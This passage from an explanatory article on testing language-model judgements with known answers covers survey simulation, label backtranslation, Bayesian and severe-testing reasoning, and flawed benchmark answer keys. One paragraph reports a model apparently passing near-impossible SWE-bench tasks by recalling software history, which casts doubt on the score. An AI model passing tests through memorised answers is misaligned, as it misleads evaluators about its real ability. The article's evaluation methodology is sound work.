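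For example, suppose a model's ratings for one claim are 2 as a man, 4 as a woman and 3 as the average person, which gives a q of 0.5. On a second claim, the ratings are 3, 5 and 4.8, which gives a q of 0.1. Each average is possible by itself, so the model passes the weak test. But the first average implies that men make up half the population, and the second implies that they make up a tenth, so the model fails the strong test. A fact-checker who wants to know whether women are unusually worried about a claim needs the average to represent the same population each time.

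The researchers ran both tests on six of the models, with four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the neutral opinion, for a total of 96 combinations. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test on at least 80% of claims, and two passed it on at least 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test.

More combinations passed the strong test, which seems odd because a fixed q between 0 and 1 puts every average between the two groups. The likely reason is that the strong test makes more allowance for chance. It checks whether the neutral ratings could be random draws from a mixture of the men's and women's ratings, and when those two sets are nearly the same, almost any mixture fits. With one wording, Titan's ratings of claims about Black Americans fitted every value of q, from a population with no men to one with no women. That counts as a pass, but a user learns very little from it about whose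 average the model is giving.

The weak test has the opposite problem, because a model can fail it over a trivial difference. If a model rates a claim 5.0 as a man and 5.1 as a woman, an average of 5.2 fails because it is a tenth of a point outside that range. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had small gender gaps on abortion and almost never passed the weak test, so some of their failures may be this trivial. Allowing a small tolerance would separate these failures from serious ones, such as an average of 5 when the groups' ratings are 2 and 4.

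The wording of the question may also cause some failures. Only one of the four wordings asks for the view of "an average person". Two ask for a neutral perspective or a neutral person, and the last names no perspective. An average person's rating has to lie between the two groups' ratings, but a neutral observer could reasonably be less worried than either group. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 passed the weak test on three of the four topics with the average-person wording. GPT-4.1's only pass also came with that wording, but it still failed on the other three topics, so the wording can't explain every failure. As with the ransom question, a tester should check that the expected result follows from the prompt.

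Including more groups makes the test easier to pass. When Neumann and colleagues added non-binary people to the simulation, more of the averages fell inside the range, because three groups usually span a wider range than two. The mixtures that then fitted the averages contained a far larger share of non-binary people than any real population does.

### Gold items and new versions of a model

The three versions of GPT-3.5 came out within eight months under the same product name. Their gender gap on the gold items went from 0.45 to 0.36 and then to 0.72. The correct gap is about zero for every version, so a team could see that the newest one was doing worse without surveying anyone. Each gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of the change between versions might be.

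The change in the gap on abortion, from 3.42 to 2.05 and then 2.37, is harder to interpret because, without the human ratings, nobody could tell whether the drop to 2.05 was an improvement.

The drift also depended on the prompt. The researchers repeated the comparison with a prompt that mentioned gender once instead of twice. The November 2023 version was the closest of the three to the human gap on gold items with the original prompt, but the furthest from it with the new prompt.

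### Newer tests of simulated opinions

All nine models are now out of date; the newest, GPT-5-mini, came out in August 2025. Later studies have mostly used other checks, and some of their results are better.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used tests registered in advance to compare simulated and real respondents' answers to 22 candidate survey questions. The rank correlation between the simulated and real average answers was 0.71. It also divided respondents into groups in four ways, and for three of these the simulation correctly predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. GPT-4 could not do this for men and women on abortion.

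The levels were less reliable. The simulated answers averaged a few walks a week, while the real respondents reported walking a few times in the past month. The simulated answers also varied less than real people's answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several earlier studies that found the same lack of variety. It also cites a 2026 result in which a statistical method that used no language model matched the best simulated respondents.

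A model may produce a gap in the right direction without simulating anyone. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), which uses a known difference between age groups as its test, cites an argument that a model can match published survey figures by estimating the population's answer directly. The argument also applies to the abortion test, because a model trained on text about the gender gap in US elections can produce a gender gap in its answers without representing how women judge a particular claim. Gold items carry less of this risk because there is no published finding for the model to repeat.

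Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, studied simulations of how susceptible people are to misinformation, a task close to fact-checking. The models put too much weight on people's attitudes and behaviour and very little on their personal networks, a pattern absent from the human data. Choi and colleagues conclude that such simulations are better for studying how models depart from human judgement than for replacing it. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion in its September 2026 report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*.

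### Making the answer key with a model

Economists use language models to label news articles or company reports as positive, neutral or negative, and usually check a sample against labels from people. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, argues that these human labels are doubtful too, because people get tired, disagree, and sometimes hand the job to a language model. Hansen proposes testing instead whether a model can rebuild a text from its label.

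In one example, the text is a bank's warning that a fall in oil prices or property values could hurt its clients, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labels it negative. The model then writes 100 new passages of about the same length and on the same general subject, all with a negative sentiment. A second program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the original. If *y* is the original and *y*₁ to *y*_N are the new passages, the score is their average similarity:

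τ = (1/N) × [cos(*y*, *y*₁) + … + cos(*y*, *y*_N)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. To set a minimum score, Hansen has the model write more negative passages and scores each one in place of the original. If the original scores lower than 95% of these, Hansen rejects the label. The bank's warning scored 0.623 against a minimum of 0.620, so the label narrowly passed.

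The method makes sense only if the model can write passages that fit a given label, so Hansen adds two conditions. The first is a known-answer test that Hansen calls annotation backtranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back. The model writes passages to fit a chosen label, then the same model labels those passages. It should recover the chosen label at least 90% of the time. The second condition, separation, is that passages written for different labels should not resemble each other.

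The known-answer test was most informative when Hansen replaced the three sentiment labels with five. Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled a news item and a Reddit comment "mostly negative". When it wrote its own passages to fit that label and then labelled them, it chose "mostly negative" only 7% of the time for the news item and 5% for the comment. This shows, without any human labels, that the model can't use "mostly negative" consistently. Definitions can help. On a test of whether the bank's warning was clear or vague, the model recovered its own label 65% of the time without a definition of clarity and 100% of the time with one.

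Across six labelling tasks and five passages, 21 of the 30 labels passed every test. All five sentiment labels on the three-label scale passed, but only two of the five clarity labels did. The method caught one clear mistake, in which the model labelled the bank's warning as discussing investments. It also rejected some sensible labels, such as one that marked a bank's earnings call as discussing technological developments, even though the call mentioned new technology twice.

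### Larger and newer models

Hansen repeated the sentiment tests with three models from early 2024. The table shows how many of the five labels passed.

| Model | Released | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | September 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 70B | January 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 8B | April 2024 | 3 | 1 |

The newest model did best, but it was also the largest, so the comparison can't separate the effects of age and size. Size made little difference among the older models. Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as Llama 8B, but the two tied on three labels. With only five passages, a difference of one pass means little.

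On the three-label scale, the models often chose the same label even when only some of them passed. They disagreed only on the Reddit comment, which Claude 4.5 Sonnet labeled negative and the others labeled neutral. The older models failed mostly because they could not meet the two conditions, so a weaker model can fail Hansen's test even when a stronger model would confirm its label.

### A weakness in the separation test

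Separation matters because without it, a model that ignores the label when it writes would pass too easily. Hansen's test for separation can hardly detect such a model. For a text labelled positive, the test measures how similar the model's positive passages are to its neutral ones and checks whether that similarity is unusually high. The baseline comes from more comparisons between positive and neutral passages by the same model, so the result will look normal about 95% of the time even if the model writes the same kind of passage for every label. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed all 55 of these tests.

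Hansen's figures can also be used to check whether the wrong labels fail. In the sentiment test on the earnings call, a text needed a score of 0.609 to pass as positive. The model's neutral passages averaged 0.626, exactly the same as the call, so a typical neutral text would also have passed as positive. The Reddit comment passed as negative with 0.580, just above the minimum of 0.575, but passages written for the other two labels scored higher, averaging 0.611 and 0.612. Subject and style seem to affect these scores more than sentiment does. On the other three passages, the wrong labels fell below the minimum, as they should.

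A better separation test would require passages with the wrong label to score below the minimum for the right label. The model has already written all the passages this test needs.

### Labels that people had already checked

Hansen also tried the method on 200 sentences from financial news, each labelled by five to eight people. All the labellers had agreed on half of the sentences, and only 50% to 66% had agreed on the other half. Removing the sentences that failed the two conditions left 166.

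| | Labels | Passed Hansen's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the human label | 130 | 104 (80%) |
| Model disagreed with the human label | 36 | 21 (58%) |

Passing the test raises the odds that a label matches the human one, but only by a factor of about 1.4. On the sentences where all the human labellers agreed, the model gave a different label seven times, and five of those seven labels passed the test.

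Hansen thinks such cases suggest that the model noticed something the human labellers missed. In one, a company expects restructuring costs of about 30 million euros. Every human labelled this neutral and the model labelled it negative, and an investor might well agree with the model. But the test can't show whether Hansen is right, because the model would also pass if it just consistently read costs as bad news. Someone with no stake in either answer would have to read the sentences.

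### Two errors that cancel

The habit just described is an example of a problem that Hansen acknowledges. Suppose a model swaps "positive" and "negative" both when it reads and when it writes. All its labels will be wrong, but it will still pass every check. It labels a cheerful text negative, and when asked for negative passages, it writes cheerful ones, which resemble the original. It labels those passages negative too, so it recovers the label every time, and its positive and negative passages are easy to tell apart.

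Hansen considers this highly unlikely, since the two errors have to cancel in both directions. That is reasonable for a word as common as "negative". The argument is weaker for a less well-defined label, because the errors can cancel if the model misunderstands the label in the same way when writing and when labelling. Hansen argues that a good labeller should also be a good writer because a language model uses the same network for both. For the same reason, a misunderstanding that affects its labelling will probably affect its writing too.

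The severity ratings are a more realistic example. Suppose the company's model treats dramatic writing as a sign of a serious incident. When asked for reports of serious incidents, it writes about screaming alarms and fleeing staff, then labels those reports serious. Its reports of minor incidents are calm, so the two kinds differ clearly. When it wrongly labels the fire drill serious, the label passes because the drill report resembles the dramatic reports the model wrote. The safety officers' limit of 10 catches the error immediately.

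Other tests that change a text and then reverse the change have related problems. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, in separate requests. The results can be compared with the originals in English, so the judge doesn't need to know the other language, but the score mixes the quality of the two translations. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) has models edit a document and then reverse the edit. A model that made neither change would return a perfect copy, so the researchers had to confirm that the models attempted the edits.

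### Borrowed and manufactured answers

The two designs have different weaknesses because their known answers come from different sources. Neumann and colleagues rely on facts that hold regardless of what the model outputs, such as that a circle is round and that this harms nobody, so a model can't pass by being consistently wrong. But people can supply such answers only for some cases, and an expectation about how men and women differ may be mistaken or stereotyped.

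Hansen's method works on almost any text, including target cases such as the valve report, for which the company's officers have no agreed answer. A pass would show that the rating fits the model's own idea of severity, but not that this idea matches the officers'. The method also needs a model that will write the texts. Hansen notes that a model may classify hate speech correctly but refuse to produce it, and such refusals would rule out testing many of the claims that fact-checkers care about. With 100 new passages per report, checking all 40,000 reports would mean generating at least four million passages.

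The company can easily combine the two. It asks the model for ten reports of minor incidents and ten of serious ones, removes the labels, shuffles the reports and has a safety officer sort them. If the model wrote a frightening account of a fire drill as a serious incident and the officer puts it in the minor pile, the model's use of "serious" differs from the officer's.

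## What does a pass show, and what does a failure show?

A reliable model should pass nearly every known-answer test, so a failure counts strongly against it. How much a pass counts in its favour depends on how likely an unreliable model would be to fail the same test. Most models would rate the toner report near 0, including many that would do badly on the company's other files, so a pass on that report gives the officers little reason to trust the model's other ratings.

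### How much one result should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, puts numbers on this. Call a model reliable if its ratings are good enough for the company to use. The probability that it is reliable, given that it passed a test, is

P(reliable | pass) = P(pass | reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(pass)

where P(pass) includes passes by reliable and unreliable models. Suppose the officers start at 50%, and a reliable model passes the test with probability 0.95. If an unreliable model passes with probability 0.6, a pass raises the 50% to only 61%:

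(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61

If an unreliable model passes with probability 0.05, the same calculation gives 95%. The table adds the effect of a failure.

| Chance that an unreliable model passes | Probability of reliability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

If a bad model has a 0.6 chance of passing, a failure changes the officers' view much more than a pass does, but if the chance is 0.05, the two results are equally informative. The asymmetry exists only because most known-answer tests are easy to pass, and they tend to be easy because the tester chose cases with clear answers. A few cases, such as the fire drill with its screaming alarms, are clear to the tester but hard for a bad model, and a pass on one of those is much stronger evidence.

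The officers won't know the figure in the first column, but they can estimate it by running the test on deliberately bad versions of the system. One version might be prompted to judge how alarming the report sounds, and another might use a much weaker model. If six of ten bad versions pass, the test is probably too easy for a pass to justify much confidence.

A single failure is weaker evidence against a model when there are many tests. A model that passes each test with probability 0.95 will fail at least one of twenty about 64% of the time, so rejecting every model with a failure would reject most models this reliable. A rating of 45 for the toner report still counts against a model, because a reliable model should almost never break such a generous limit.

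### Severe testing

The idea that a claim earns support by surviving a test it could have failed goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who called such tests severe. Mayo (2025) writes in *Severe Testing* that Popper never worked the idea out adequately. She sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

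Here the hypothesis is that the model rates severity reliably. A pass on the toner report meets the first condition but hardly meets the second. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) calls the extreme case, in which a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement, "bad evidence, no test". An example would be swapping supervisors' names in reports to test a model that answers 50 to everything.

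A claim can be probable and still be poorly tested. If a model comes from a respected developer, the officers might start out 95% sure that it is reliable. A pass on a test that unreliable models pass 60% of the time raises their confidence to 97%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the developer's reputation, so the company should not present it as a result of its own testing.

Mayo also warns against testing a hypothesis by comparing it with only one alternative. Her paper discusses an example in which someone sees a white swan and compares two hypotheses, that 90% of swans are white and that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the second, so the comparison strongly favors the first. But seeing one white swan does almost nothing to rule out other proportions, such as 30% or 60%.

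The officers could make the same mistake with a model that always answers 50. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that their model is reliable, a 25% chance that it always answers 50, and a 25% chance that it rates how dramatic the writing is. It then rates the toner report below 10 and the explosion above 90, which rules out a model that always answers 50. But a model that rates drama would always pass this pair of tests. If a reliable model would pass with probability 0.95, the probability that theirs is reliable rises only to 66%, and the probability that it rates drama rises to 34%.

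Another explosion report would leave these figures almost unchanged. The fire drill would separate the two remaining possibilities, a reliable model and one that responds to drama. If the reliable model passes it 95% of the time and the other only 5%, a pass raises the probability that the model is reliable from 66% to 97%. The best next test is therefore one that the most plausible bad model would fail.

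Some researchers dispute that a test's severity should matter once the data are in. Statisticians call the ratio of the two chances of passing, such as 0.95 to 0.6, a Bayes factor. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers hold that the Bayes factor depends only on the results obtained, however severe the test was. In a reply to them, Mayo objects that this ignores how the results were selected.

Suppose one of the company's prompts in the earlier example passes all ten tests. A reliable prompt that passes each test with probability 0.95 would pass all ten with probability 0.60, compared with 0.028 for a bad prompt. The Bayes factor is about 21, whether the company tried one prompt or 20. For Mayo, however, the perfect score is weak evidence if the company tried 20, because there is a 44% chance that at least one of 20 bad prompts would pass all ten tests.

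A Bayesian can reach a similar conclusion by starting from a lower probability that the prompt is reliable. If only one prompt in 20 is reliable, the perfect score raises that probability from 5% to 53%. Someone who starts at 50% gets 95%, which is far too confident if most of the prompts were bad. On either view, anyone who reports a perfect score should also report how many prompts the company tried.

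### When a model passes every test

Suppose the model passes all of *n* independent tests, and *p* is its true failure rate on cases of that kind. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If a surgeon has done 60 operations without a certain complication, its true rate could still be 5%.

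| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even if the company had drawn 20 reports at random from its 40,000 and the model had rated them all correctly, about 5,600 of the 40,000 ratings could still be wrong.

The limit can mislead people who use it as a best guess, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such limits may cause problems in later calculations and that it is better to use all the available information. For example, suppose similar models failed 2 of 40 comparable tests. Pooling those with the 20 new passes gives 2 failures in 60, or 3.3%. A company that planned its staffing around the 13.9% limit would hire about four times as many people to correct ratings as it probably needs. But the 3.3% estimate relies on the assumption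 that the new model resembles the old ones, which is hard to defend when a new version may behave quite differently.

### Which tests count as separate

The formula assumes that each test gives the model a new chance to fail. Running the toner report 300 times doesn't do that. If the model handles the report correctly once, it will probably do so every time, and the 300 passes show only that its rating of this report is stable.

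Variants of one template have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose the company writes 20 templates and fills each in 15 ways, with different names, dates and machines, and the model passes all 300 tests. If the variants were independent, the upper limit would be 1.0%. If a model that passes one variant always passes the other 14, the 300 tests count as only 20, and the limit is 13.9%.

Survey statisticians use a formula for cases in between. With *m* variants of each template and a correlation of ρ between the results for variants of the same template, *N* tests are worth roughly

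*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 38, and the limit is about 7.7%. But the company can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because it needs some failures to see whether they cluster. The cautious choice is to count templates. Even these may overlap. A printer without toner, a jammed copier and a flat mouse battery are three templates but nearly the same test.

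The limit also applies only to cases like those the company tested. Passes on three hundred varied but obvious reports would support a low failure rate on obvious reports, which are not representative of the files.

It is sometimes reasonable to argue from known cases to unknown ones. In an example from Mayo's book, a traveller returns from a trip and three bathroom scales all show that she has gained four to five pounds. To check them, she weighs herself holding three one-pound books, and every scale registers the extra three pounds. It would be a strange coincidence if all three scales measured the books correctly and went wrong only on her own weight. The argument is strong because a scale responds to a pound of books and a pound of body weight in the same way. A language model may use different clues for a tank explosion and a stuck valve, so its success on one is weaker evidence about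 the other.

### Four possible causes of a failure

When an output differs from its expected value, the model may have made a mistake, the question may be unclear, the response scale may not suit the model, or the expected value may be wrong. Only a mistake by the model is a reason to distrust its judgment, although a company that keeps a bad question or scale will still get bad ratings.

The company can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

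| Suspected cause | What the company does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Gives the report to officers who have seen neither the limit nor the rating | Their answers fall outside the limit or vary widely |
| Question | Rewords the instructions and keeps the report and scale | The failure disappears, including on new reports of the same kind |
| Scale | Asks which of two reports is worse, or offers words instead of numbers | The model orders the reports correctly but its numbers miss the limits |
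| Model | Writes new reports with and without the suspected feature | The failure follows the feature |

It makes sense to check the expectation first, because the other checks depend on it being right. Those checks also have to use fresh reports at some point, or the company may just tune the wording until one case passes.

In the worked example, the model rated the fire drill between 30 and 40 against a limit of 10. It gave the toner report a 5 and the empty form a 0, so it can use low numbers and the scale is probably not the problem. Suppose two officers who are new to the case rate the drill 2 and 5, which supports the limit. The company then adds to the prompt that severity means harm that happened or nearly happened, and the rating falls only to 33. When the drill report is rewritten in flat prose, it gets a 6, while a new report about a noisy but harmless alarm test gets a 38. These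 further results are also invented, but together they would show that the model is responding to dramatic writing.

A failure can have more than one cause, and the most likely one depends on the kind of test. The ransom estimates that fell below the experts' minimum came from an ambiguous question. In tests that edit a text automatically, the edit itself often causes the failure. About 60% of the violations that Cho and colleagues read were real faults, and only one came from a relation that made no sense for the text, so an investigator should read the edited text before questioning the relation.

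### Models that avoid "Strongly Agree"

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) illustrates a problem with the response scale. Gürdal and Torul gave 15 models 885 statements about economics that a panel of prominent economists had already answered. Each model chose from five answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". The economists chose "Strongly Agree" in 13.1% of their responses, and the models did so in 0.1% of theirs.

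A model can fail a test because its answer differs from the expected one only in emphasis. Suppose a tester picks a statement that nearly every economist strongly supports and requires a model to choose "Strongly Agree". Almost every model would fail, many of them by choosing "Agree". These failures wouldn't show that the models don't know basic economics, because 14 of the 15 models came within one step of the economists' most common answer on at least 85% of the statements.

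The models don't avoid extreme answers in general. They chose "Strongly Disagree" 2.7% of the time, close to the economists' 3.1%. A tester could therefore check whether the label is the problem by reversing the statement so that the expected answer becomes "Strongly Disagree". If the model then chooses that answer, its position on the original statement was already correct.

Gürdal and Torul tried to recover the models' views from the short reasons the models gave. For each statement, they had a model write five sample reasons, one for each possible answer. They then measured how similar each tested model's reason was to each sample and turned the similarities into weights that add up to 100%. "Strongly Agree" received an average weight of 22.3%, and they conclude that the models' reasoning shows much more conviction than their votes.

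That conclusion is less secure than the finding about the votes, because the method may be misreading the reasons. The average weights of the five answers ranged from 13.9% to 24.2%, close to the 20% that random matching would give each. The reasons also predicted the economists' most common answer less well than the votes did. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best model on this measure, the share of exact matches was 64.6% using the votes and 37.6% using the reasons.

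A simpler remedy is to accept either "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". A model that agrees with everything would then pass, so the tester needs to balance the set with statements that economists reject.

### An answer key that rejected correct answers

The earlier calculations assumed that the expected answer was right. Suppose instead that it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a reliable model fails the test 95% of the time, because it gives the true answer. Assume also that an unreliable model fails 40% of the time whether the expected answer is right or wrong. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is reliable from 50% to 26%, compared with 11% if the expected answer were certain to be right. The failure also raises the probability that the expected answer is wrong from 10% to 25%.

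If the officers begin 90% sure that the model is reliable, a failure raises the probability that the expectation is wrong to 54%. The more reliable the model, the more often its failures will be due to mistakes in the answer key. Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. In each problem, a model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct.

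OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. To address this, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

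The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem called for a program to read a certain kind of note in the code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a model that solved the problem with a function of another name failed.

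In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, but it still amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If nobody could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Most of the gap between that best score and 100% would then have come from errors in the answer key.

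Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" option that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the software had added such an option around that version. A pass on such a task is a reason to doubt the score, because a capable model that had never seen the answer would probably have failed. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

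Having three reviewers per problem had not prevented this. The company's officers have an easier job, because a generous limit on a severity rating is harder to get wrong than a detailed software test. They should still expect a few mistakes in any long list of known answers, and checking the cases the model fails is a good way to find them.

### Outdated, contested and biased expectations

An expectation can be wrong even when every expert shares it. Mayo's book reports that doctors once agreed that hormone replacement therapy helped prevent heart disease in women after menopause. They were so confident that many thought it unethical to risk giving women a placebo. When researchers ran a large randomised trial, the women on the therapy had a higher risk of heart disease. The earlier studies had repeatedly found a benefit because women who took hormones were healthier, better educated and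 less often obese to begin with.

Before the trial, a tester could have written "hormone therapy lowers the risk of heart disease" as a known answer, and a model that said the opposite would have failed. Any number of doctors would have approved that answer, because they all relied on the same flawed studies. Recording the basis for each expectation is more useful than adding reviewers. "A circle is round" follows from a definition, so no model output can overturn it. A belief about cause and effect based on observational studies can turn out to be false, so testers should investigate a failure on it before rejecting the model. Such an expectation also needs a date and a precise scope, since doctors now think, as Mayo notes, that the therapy does benefit some groups of women.

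Other expected answers are disputed among experts. In the economics study, the models seemed to do worse on more recent questions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty. They used the economists' most common answer as the standard, and warn that it is a poor measure of correctness when, for example, only 40% of the panel chose it. A model that gives a different answer on such a question disagrees with the largest group of economists but may not be wrong. SaferAI's two panels of security experts also gave very different estimates, so an estimator could not have matched both. When experts disagree this much, the tester should drop the case or set limits wide enough to include both views.

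Past decisions can contain prejudice, which makes them risky to use as known answers even though organisations have so many of them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an admissions program at St George's Medical School that had learned from earlier decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. In a test against those same decisions, the program would have looked accurate and a fair program would have scored worse.

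The company's old severity ratings could have this problem. Suppose that for years the officers rated injuries to contractors lower than the same injuries to employees. A model that treated the two alike would fail a known-answer test based on those ratings. Similarly, if a test's expectation about how men and women differ comes from a stereotype, a model that repeats the stereotype will pass.

Coston proposes a check for algorithms that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The tester names at least one outcome that the algorithm may reasonably predict, such as a student's later grades, and one that it should not be predicting, such as race. The tester then adjusts the predictions to suit each outcome and measures the average error. The algorithm passes only if

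error on the forbidden outcome > error on every permitted outcome

For the company, the permitted outcome could be whether the injured person missed more than a week of work, and the forbidden outcome could be whether that person was a contractor. If the ratings predict who was a contractor as well as they predict who had a long absence, something is wrong with the ratings.

In this check, a pass is more informative than a failure. Coston designed it so that an algorithm will rarely pass if it predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as a permitted one. A failure is inconclusive because the check may miss a real difference, for instance when the sample is small. In the paper's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but failed for race, which doesn't prove that it was predicting race.

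### When the model may be right

A tester who treats every surprising output as an error can't learn from the ones that are correct. If the company's model gives the stuck valve a 70 when all the officers expected at most 30, the score may be too high, or it may reflect a detail the officers missed, such as a pressure reading already close to the tank's limit.

Finding out takes evidence that doesn't depend on the model. An engineer could calculate how soon the tank would have burst, or the company could look up what happened in plants where nobody noticed the valve. The officers can use the model's explanation to decide where to look, but they shouldn't rely on it alone, because a model can write a sensible reason for a bad number. If the evidence supports the higher rating, the officers correct the expectation and write a new test, since they have seen the model's answer to the old one.

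The opposite danger is that someone who wants the model to pass will explain away every failure. Mayo's book describes a Duke University program meant to predict which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. Its developers discarded more than half of the original samples, keeping those that fitted the program best. Over 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. When researchers elsewhere kept the test data separate and included the samples that fitted poorly, the program's predictions were no better than chance.

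Discarding failed tests one at a time can have the same effect, even if each decision looks reasonable. People tend to examine failures more closely than passes, as OpenAI did when it audited only problems that a model had struggled with. Its audit therefore provides little evidence about tests that may have accepted wrong solutions. When the officers review failed tests, they should mix in some that the model passed and hide which are which. If the expected answers are wrong about equally often in both groups, correcting only the failures would make the model look better than it is.

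## Why can a model pass the clear cases and fail the ordinary ones?

A model can pass the clear cases and fail the ordinary ones partly because errors of the same size are more likely to reverse the order of two reports when their true severities are close. Suppose the company's model makes a random error on every report, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two thirds of its ratings land within 15 points of the true severity. If two reports have true severities of 5 and 95, the model puts them in the wrong order only when its two errors together close the 90-point gap, which happens about once in 90,000 pairs. If the true severities are 45 and 55, the gap is only 10 points, and the model gets the order wrong almost a third of the time.

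If *d* is the true gap between two reports and σ is the standard deviation of the error, the chance that the model orders them correctly is

Φ(*d* ÷ (σ × √2))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its average, and the √2 accounts for the error in both ratings. The results below are for σ = 15.

| True gap between the reports | Chance of the right order |
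|---|---|
| 90 points | 99.999% |
| 60 points | 99.8% |
| 30 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 83% |
| 10 points | 68% |

The correlation between the ratings and the true severities depends on the choice of reports in a similar way. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true severities in the test set, the correlation is

*s* ÷ √(*s*² + σ²)

| True severities in the test set | *s* | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
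| Half at 5, half at 95 | 45.0 | 0.95 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 28.9 | 0.89 |
| Spread evenly from 20 to 80 | 17.3 | 0.76 |
| Spread evenly from 40 to 60 | 5.8 | 0.36 |

The model is equally good in every row. A company that tested it on twenty trivial reports and twenty disasters could correctly report a correlation of 0.95, then find the ratings almost useless for sorting the rest of its files. The same problem can occur away from the middle of the scale. Reports spread evenly from 5 to 25 would also give a correlation of 0.36, because they are just as close together.

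Tests with tight limits are harder to pass than order tests. If a trivial report has a true severity of 5 and the limit is 10, this model would exceed the limit in 37% of runs, provided its errors are as large on trivial reports as on ordinary ones. A few such tests would then expose it. But a model that is typically off by 2 points on toner reports and by 15 on slips and stuck valves would nearly always stay within the limit.

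Averaging several ratings helps if the error is different each time. The average of nine ratings would have an error of 5 points instead of 15, and the model would then order the reports at 45 and 55 correctly 92% of the time. Averaging doesn't help with an error that the model repeats in every run, such as treating near misses as harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to extreme-groups designs in psychology, which compare only the people with the highest and lowest scores on some trait. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues warned in 2005 that these designs make a relationship easier to detect but exaggerate its strength. Known-answer tests at the extremes involve the same trade-off, because they can efficiently detect whether a model responds to severity at all but are a poor measure of how well it does so.

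### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors have studied this problem for decades as spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) recounts that promising new diagnostic tests repeatedly disappointed once doctors began to use them. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein traced the problem to the choice of patients. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, they observed that a test's accuracy could vary with the severity and location of a disease. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* explains that accuracy varies because most tests divide a continuous quantity into "positive" and "negative", and because groups of patients differ in how ill they are.

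Two later studies examined how much the choice of patients affects a test's measured accuracy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, both compared the diagnostic odds ratios of studies with and without a particular weakness. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that it was three times as high in studies that compared known patients with a separate healthy group as in studies of people whom doctors were trying to diagnose. Rutjes and colleagues (2006) found it 4.9 times as high in studies that used severe cases and healthy people, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 37.

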